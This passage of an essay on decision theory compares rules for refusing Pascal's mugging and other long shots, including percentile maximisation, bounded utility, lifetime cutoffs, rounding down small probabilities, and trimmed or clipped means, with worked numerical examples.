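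With a tie-breaker to secure strict dominance, the percentile rule can meet every condition except independence. Bounded utility can fully satisfy both independence and Russell's principle about learning, but it must either let known distant facts matter or accept that sometimes no improvement in one part of the universe could make up for losses elsewhere. For someone who wants to refuse long shots, bounded utility looks like the better option.

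### Leaving some choices open

A theory can also permit long shots without requiring them. Tarsney's permissive theory, for example, lets an agent take or refuse the mugger's offer when neither option dominates. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because it doesn't imply that paying the mugger is worse than refusing. The theory also leaves many ordinary risks undecided when background uncertainty is small.

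In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney suggests that such an agent could avoid cyclic choices by starting with few fixed preferences and treating each choice as a commitment that limits later ones. In the case with 1,000 states, it could accept the first 999 offers but would then have to refuse the last, leaving it with 1,000 units for certain when it could have kept 1,001. Tarsney grants that accepting so many offers may be unreasonable, but doesn't think it is clearly irrational. A median maximiser has less freedom, since its percentile determines which offer to refuse.

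Moral uncertainty may make fanaticism hard to avoid even for people who reject it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides their confidence among several moral theories, each of which ranks options by expected utility. The person also maximises expected utility when weighing the theories against each other. If they prefer any option that is better according to every theory, their utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. That sum is unbounded if even one unbounded function has positive weight, so even slight confidence in a fanatical theory makes the person fanatical.

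The theorem doesn't cover someone who has some confidence in the percentile rule, which doesn't maximise expected utility. But that person still needs a way to weigh the rule against expected value theory, and multiplying confidence by stakes would make them vulnerable to the mugger again. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) responds to the deathbed case by arguing that people can use decision theory where it works and set it aside where it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history. This would let someone refuse both the mugger and the devil's later offers without a general rule. But it doesn't support the percentile rule in particular, which is also a formal theory and can go wrong when only a few thousand lives are at stake, as the rescue system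 shows.

How much anyone should give up to avoid fanaticism depends on how far we can trust the intuition against it. Wilkinson doubts that we can trust it far, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

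That evidence doesn't show that refusing the mugger is a mistake, since one in 10 quadrillion is far smaller than 1%. But as with Mennen's comparison of the mugger and the seat belt, a defender of the percentile rule can't appeal to the difference, because the rule ignores both chances when nothing else is uncertain.

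## Compromises between the percentile and the average

Many people would like a rule that agrees with expected value about house insurance and seat belts but still lets them refuse the mugger. Several proposals try to do this by combining averages with percentiles or cutoffs. They differ in which improbable events the agent ignores and in whether it ever pays the mugger. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume that nothing else in the agent's life is uncertain.

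### Averaging several percentiles

In *Mean of quantiles*, Armstrong (2015) suggested scoring a policy by the average of its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The agent can also divide the distribution into n equally probable parts and average the n − 1 percentiles that separate them. Armstrong suspected that this score approaches the ordinary average as n grows, and a commenter, gjm, showed that it does whenever the average exists. A percentile chosen uniformly at random has the same distribution as the policy's outcomes, so averaging many evenly spaced percentiles comes close to averaging the outcomes themselves.

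Take again the gamble with a 10% chance of −50, a 60% chance of 10, a 25% chance of 20 and a 5% chance of 200:

| Parts (n) | Score | Score if the top prize is 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 80,814 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 98,104 |
| No limit (the average) | 16 | 100,006 |

The score doesn't move steadily from the median to the average. With ten parts it is below both, because the 10% chance of a loss is just large enough to count but the 5% chance of the top prize is too small.

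An agent using this rule ignores any jackpot whose lifetime probability is 1/n or less, which is 25% or less with the three quartiles. Above that threshold, the jackpot's contribution to an option's value grows without limit as the jackpot gets larger. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, Bostrom's Pascal therefore refuses until n exceeds 10 quadrillion, and then pays if the promised reward is large enough. Armstrong noted that the agent pays when n is large enough.

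With background uncertainty, the quartile version behaves much like the median. If utility from the rest of life is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000, the agent gives up 5 units for a chance at an enormous reward when that chance is above about 0.34%, compared with 0.4% for the median.

Armstrong also hoped to use the rule for distributions that have no average. For a Cauchy distribution, the percentiles on either side of the centre cancel, so the score is the centre for every n. For the St Petersburg game, the quartiles are 2, 2 and 4, which average to a price of 2.67, while 1,024 parts give a price of about 10. The price rises roughly as log₂ n, so this game still has no finite value in the limit. Armstrong wanted the extended average to add up across gambles, as ordinary averages do, so that an agent could score them separately, but gjm suspected that it doesn't add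 up this way.

### Imagining many copies of one life

The idea for *Mean of quantiles* came from a comment by Houshalter, who had proposed another mixture. If we repeatedly drew n results at random from the distribution and averaged each set, we would get a distribution of averages. The agent scores the policy by its median. With n = 1 this is the ordinary median, and as n grows it approaches the mean.

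Dividing every total by n doesn't change their order, so the agent ranks policies as a median maximiser would if it were going to live n independent lives and add up the results. The earlier thresholds for repeated gambles therefore apply to imagined repetitions too. With n = 100, the agent ignores a lone jackpot or catastrophe if its lifetime probability is below about 0.7%, since 1 − 0.5^(1/100) = 0.69%. Houshalter's rough figure was 1%.

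This helps with insurance. A median maximiser with no other uncertainty will pay nothing to insure a $300,000 house against a 1% chance of fire. With n = 100 imagined lives, the median total number of fires is one, so the agent will pay up to $3,000 per life, which is the expected loss. But the result depends awkwardly on n. With 68 imagined lives the agent will pay nothing, and with 69 it will pay up to $4,348.

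Imagined repetition also differs from real repetition when risks have a common cause. In the earlier example of the geological fault, more years in the same town could never raise the risk of an earthquake above 1%. But each imagined life has a separate 1% chance that the fault exists. In 100 such lives, the chance that at least one has a fault is 63%, so the agent takes precautions.

The same applies to whether muggers have magical powers. Pascal starts paying at about 6.9 quadrillion imagined lives, when a reward in at least one of them becomes more likely than not. Each lost wallet takes away one happy day, so losing 6.9 quadrillion wallets takes away far less than the promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days would add. Under Armstrong's earlier suggestion of adding hypothetical choices, the agent could imagine a million houses and no muggers. Here it can't, because a single n applies to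 everything in its life, but n still has to be chosen.

### Sotala's lifetime cutoff

Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) ties the cutoff to the number of chances an agent will actually have. Sotala defended expected value because of how it performs over the long run, but thought that some gambles are so improbable that a lifetime of bets isn't long enough. Suppose someone offers you a deal that you think has a 10⁻²¹ probability of creating 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. Even if you made one such deal every second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion in all, the probability that none of them succeeded would be 0.999999999998.

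Sotala therefore proposed ignoring a deal if the agent expects that kind of deal to pay off fewer than R times in its life, and using expected value for the rest. R expresses the agent's attitude to risk, and Sotala began with R = 1. In his example, a world lasts for 1,000 units of time and the agent always takes the same action:

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of paying off | Expected utility per attempt | Expected number of payoffs | Score |
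|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | 10 to the power of Graham's number | about 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent chooses C and ignores B, although B's expected utility is incomparably larger. A median maximiser would also choose C. An agent that maximised the 5th percentile would choose A, because 200 attempts at C have a 13% chance of never paying off.

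Sotala's rule has a sudden threshold. If the world lasted 495 units of time, the agent could attempt C 99 times and would expect 0.99 payoffs, so C would score zero and the agent would choose A. Five more units would raise C's score from zero to 2,000. A commenter made the same complaint about disasters that strike slightly more or slightly less often than once in an 80-year life.

Armstrong asked in the comments whether R = 1 amounts to maximising the median, and it nearly does. An event expected once in many independent chances has a 63% probability of happening at least once. R = 1 therefore sets the same threshold as the 37th percentile for jackpots and the 63rd for catastrophes. The median corresponds to R = 0.69 in both cases. Lowering R makes the agent notice rarer events of both kinds, which no single percentile can do. At R = 0.01, the agent notices jackpots about as readily as someone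 maximising the 99th percentile, and catastrophes about as readily as someone maximising the 1st.

Sotala conceded that R = 1 is probably too high, because an agent using it wouldn't wear a seat belt. A critic added that the agent wouldn't buy fire insurance or eat healthily either, and objected that choosing a lower number just defines the mugging away "by fiat". But a wide range of lower values works for both the seat belt and the mugging. If never wearing a seat belt adds 1% to the lifetime risk of death, an agent with any R between about two in a trillion and one in a hundred would wear the belt and refuse all 1.9 billion deals. These two cases don't determine what the agent should do about a disaster with a lifetime chance of, say, one in 100,000, which it would take into account under some values in that range and ignore under others.

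*Some thoughts on fanaticism* also treats wearing a seat belt as a way to reduce an overall risk. It concludes that wearing one isn't fanatical and doesn't intuitively support making arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff.

Another commenter objected to making rational choice depend on how long someone expects to live. If a person is frozen for 1,000 years and then lives for another hundred, it is unclear whether the frozen years count towards their lifespan. Sotala replied that lifespan already matters. A deal with a 99% chance of killing you immediately and a 1% chance of giving you 20 extra healthy years is terrible now but attractive on your deathbed. That is true, but an expected-value maximiser would judge the deal the same way, without needing a cutoff that changes with lifespan.

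### Treating very small probabilities as zero

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends a simpler cutoff, which treats very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton argues that expected-utility maximisers can needlessly end up poor and close to death. Kosonen reports that Monton sets his own cutoff at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he considers 50 tails in a row with a fair coin too improbable to matter, and that he thinks each person may choose a different one.

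With that cutoff, the St Petersburg game is worth 50 units, since only the first 50 possible prizes count and each adds 1 unit. Pascal turns the mugger away, but if he had given the promise a probability of one in a quadrillion instead of one in 10 quadrillion, it would have counted in full, and a large enough promise would have persuaded him to hand over his wallet.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different reason for ignoring tiny probabilities. Our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes definite probabilities, so we sometimes have good reason to round their probabilities down to zero. This argument is more persuasive in cases like Pascal's mugging than in the St Petersburg game, where we can calculate the exact chance of any number of tails.

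An agent that treats probabilities below a cutoff as zero will refuse every bet on the possibilities it excludes, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. For instance, it would turn down a one-cent ticket that paid a fortune if such a possibility came true, even if the chance was only slightly below the cutoff.

A more basic problem is deciding what has to be improbable before we can ignore it. One of Sotala's commenters imagined that eating badly adds a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time can ignore them all. But if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is 63%, so someone who considers them together should eat well. The commenter found it very strange that our choice depends on how we group the possibilities.

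Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a lottery that makes the grouping problem even more obvious. The agent receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and 1,000. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but each result has a probability of about 0.1%, so an agent who ignores results with probabilities below 1% would ignore all of them.

Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as the same if and only if the agent is indifferent between them. This groups the diseases together if they are all equally bad. But if no two are exactly equally bad, they again count as a million separate outcomes, each of which the agent can ignore.

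A percentile avoids this problem because it depends on the chance of ending at a given level or below, not on the chance of any one outcome. Suppose each disease lowers lifetime utility by between 900 and 1,000 units, no two by the same amount, and healthy eating lowers it by 10. Bad eating leads to a loss of at least 900 with 63% probability, so its median is at least 900 units below perfect health, compared with only 10 for healthy eating. Splitting or merging the disease categories doesn't change how the possible lives rank from worst to best. A median maximiser would ignore the diseases if their combined probability were only 30%, but it would do so however they were categorised.

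Outcome-by-outcome cutoffs can also rank a dominated gamble first. In one of Kosonen's examples the cutoff is 3%, and the agent rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%:

| Gamble | Chance of $0 | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 | Value after ignoring the $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 50% | 1% | $5.05 |
| B | 49% | 49% | 2% | $5.00 |

B is A with one percentage point of probability moved from $10 to $100. The agent still prefers A, because the move lowers the chance of $10 and raises only the chance of a prize that the agent ignores.

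The agent could instead ignore improbable states of the world, but Kosonen shows that this can make the agent's preferences circular. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the agent ignores any state with a probability below 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise.

- Between A and B, only two states matter, with probabilities of 2% and 98%. The agent ignores neither and prefers A, which is worth $20 on average.
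- Between B and C, the number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%. The agent ignores it and prefers B.
- Between A and C, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states. The agent ignores both and prefers C, which pays $1 where A pays nothing.

Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that this problem affects anyone who ignores small probabilities. They need a way to tell which ones to ignore, and that method either gives fanatical verdicts itself or leads to circular preferences.

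### Trimming the tails

The trimmed mean, which statisticians have long used, is a compromise that avoids the grouping problem. It discards the lowest x% and the highest x% of a distribution and averages the rest. As a commenter on *Mean of quantiles* noted, x = 0 gives the mean and x = 50 gives the median. Philosophers call the same rule "tail discounting". Kosonen takes it from Beckstead and Thomas, who refined Monton's view, and adds that ordinary expected utility can break ties.

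Pruss prefers to clip the tails. The agent finds the utility that it has at most an ε/2 chance of exceeding and lowers everything above it to that level. It then raises the worst outcomes in the same way and takes the average. Pruss applies this to whole policies, as Armstrong did with the median. If each decision were clipped separately, someone who lived forever could turn down a small chance of a gigantic benefit every day, and so miss a benefit that accepting every day would almost certainly have brought. Over a whole policy, small chances that come often enough add up to more than the clipped share, so they still affect the average.

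Clipping and trimming both respond to repeated chances much sooner than the median does. In yttrium's lottery, each ticket costs 1 unit and has a one in a million chance of paying 10 million. An agent that clips 0.5% at each end starts buying when 5,013 tickets are on offer, while a median maximiser waits for 693,147. An agent that trims 0.5% at each end waits for about 5,570, because at first trimming removes most of the lives in which it wins. Clipping has a more sudden threshold. The agent that clips values 5,012 tickets at a loss of 5,012 units, but with one more ticket it values them at a gain of about 45,000.

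Neither trimming nor clipping lets the mugger succeed just by returning. If an agent trims or clips 0.5% and assigns a probability below 0.5% to muggers being able to deliver at all, the reward stays in the tail however many times they meet.

Kosonen points out that tail discounting can recommend paying the mugger if the agent already has a large enough chance of an equally great outcome for unrelated reasons. Suppose Pascal thinks he has a 5% chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days in heaven, and he trims 1% of the probability at each end. Outcomes that good then lie partly outside the tail, so they still count. The mugger's offer of the same number of days, with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, is worth about 97 days to Pascal, so he hands over a wallet worth one day. A median maximiser with the same 5% chance of heaven would refuse.

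Kosonen also describes a version that clips the gains and losses an option would bring compared with doing nothing. Under this version, Pascal refuses the mugger whatever he believes about heaven. But the version ignores background uncertainty, so it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

Relatedly, Tarsney points out that tail discounting can be as fanatical as expected value about small shifts in middling probabilities. If an agent trims 1% of the probability from each tail, raising its chance of a million units from 49.9999% to 50.0001% is worth about 2 units to it. That is far more sensible than the median maximiser, who would give up nearly a million units for the same shift. But if the prize were a trillion times larger, the shift would be worth about 2 trillion units, so trimming does not protect the agent from long shots of this kind.

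Trimming also violates independence, as one of Kosonen's examples shows. Suppose an agent that trims 1% at each end must accept or refuse a coin flip that wins $1 or loses $1 million. It refuses. Now suppose it has only a 2% chance of facing this choice and otherwise receives $1. Planning to refuse the flip gives a 98% chance of $1 and a trimmed mean of about $0.99. Planning to accept gives a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of the loss. Trimming removes the loss, so the trimmed mean is $1 and the agent plans to accept, however large the loss is. An agent that maximised the 2nd percentile would make the same plan.

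When the time comes to choose, the agent will want to refuse the flip. Because it foresees this, it will pay a fee at the start for an otherwise identical arrangement that gives it no choice, although it could have had the same chances for free by keeping to its plan. A resolute agent saves the fee but has to accept an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1. Kosonen says that no reasonable view recommends this choice, and that having planned it doesn't make it reasonable.

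### What makes one compromise better than another

Each of these rules requires the agent to choose a number, such as n, R or the share to trim. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Lumifer asked what the compromise was supposed to optimise and what criteria distinguish a good compromise from a bad one.

Statisticians can answer this question when they estimate the centre of a population from a sample, because they can measure how widely each method's estimates scatter around the true value. gjm explained that for large samples from a normal distribution, the mean is as precise as any unbiased method can be, while the median has an efficiency of only about 0.64. The median may do better when the tails are fatter. But gjm also noted that Armstrong's agent already knows the whole distribution and has nothing to estimate. It wants a number for ranking policies, and there is no true value to compare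 that number with.

Houshalter answered that the choice is somewhat subjective, provided the agent avoids inconsistency, and that a rule should be judged by how well it matches the behaviour we want. Lumifer then asked what behaviour that is. Houshalter's test is weak here, because if we adjust n until the agent buys insurance and refuses muggers, the rule repeats judgments we had already made. It can still apply them consistently, but its result in a new case between those two depends on which of many suitable values of n we picked.

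Mennen described a compromise that satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it isn't open to the money pump above. For example, if an agent thinks a world's goodness is proportional to n, the number of happy people in it, the agent chooses an increasing function f, averages f(n) instead of n, and converts the result back into a number of people. If f has an upper limit, as the arctangent does, the rule is a form of bounded utility and the agent can refuse the mugger.

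But someone also has to choose f. With arctan(n), one happy person for certain is better than a 50% chance of any number of happy people and otherwise none. With arctan(n/1,000), a chance of about 0.064% can be better than one happy person for certain, if the number of people is large enough. Houshalter was uneasy about any such function, because 1,000 deaths seem to be objectively 1,000 times as bad as one. Mennen replied that a utility function in this sense is defined by the bets you would accept and doesn't tell you which bets you should accept. If that is right, Lumifer's question applies to Mennen's rule too, since an agent has to decide which long shots are worth taking before it can choose f.
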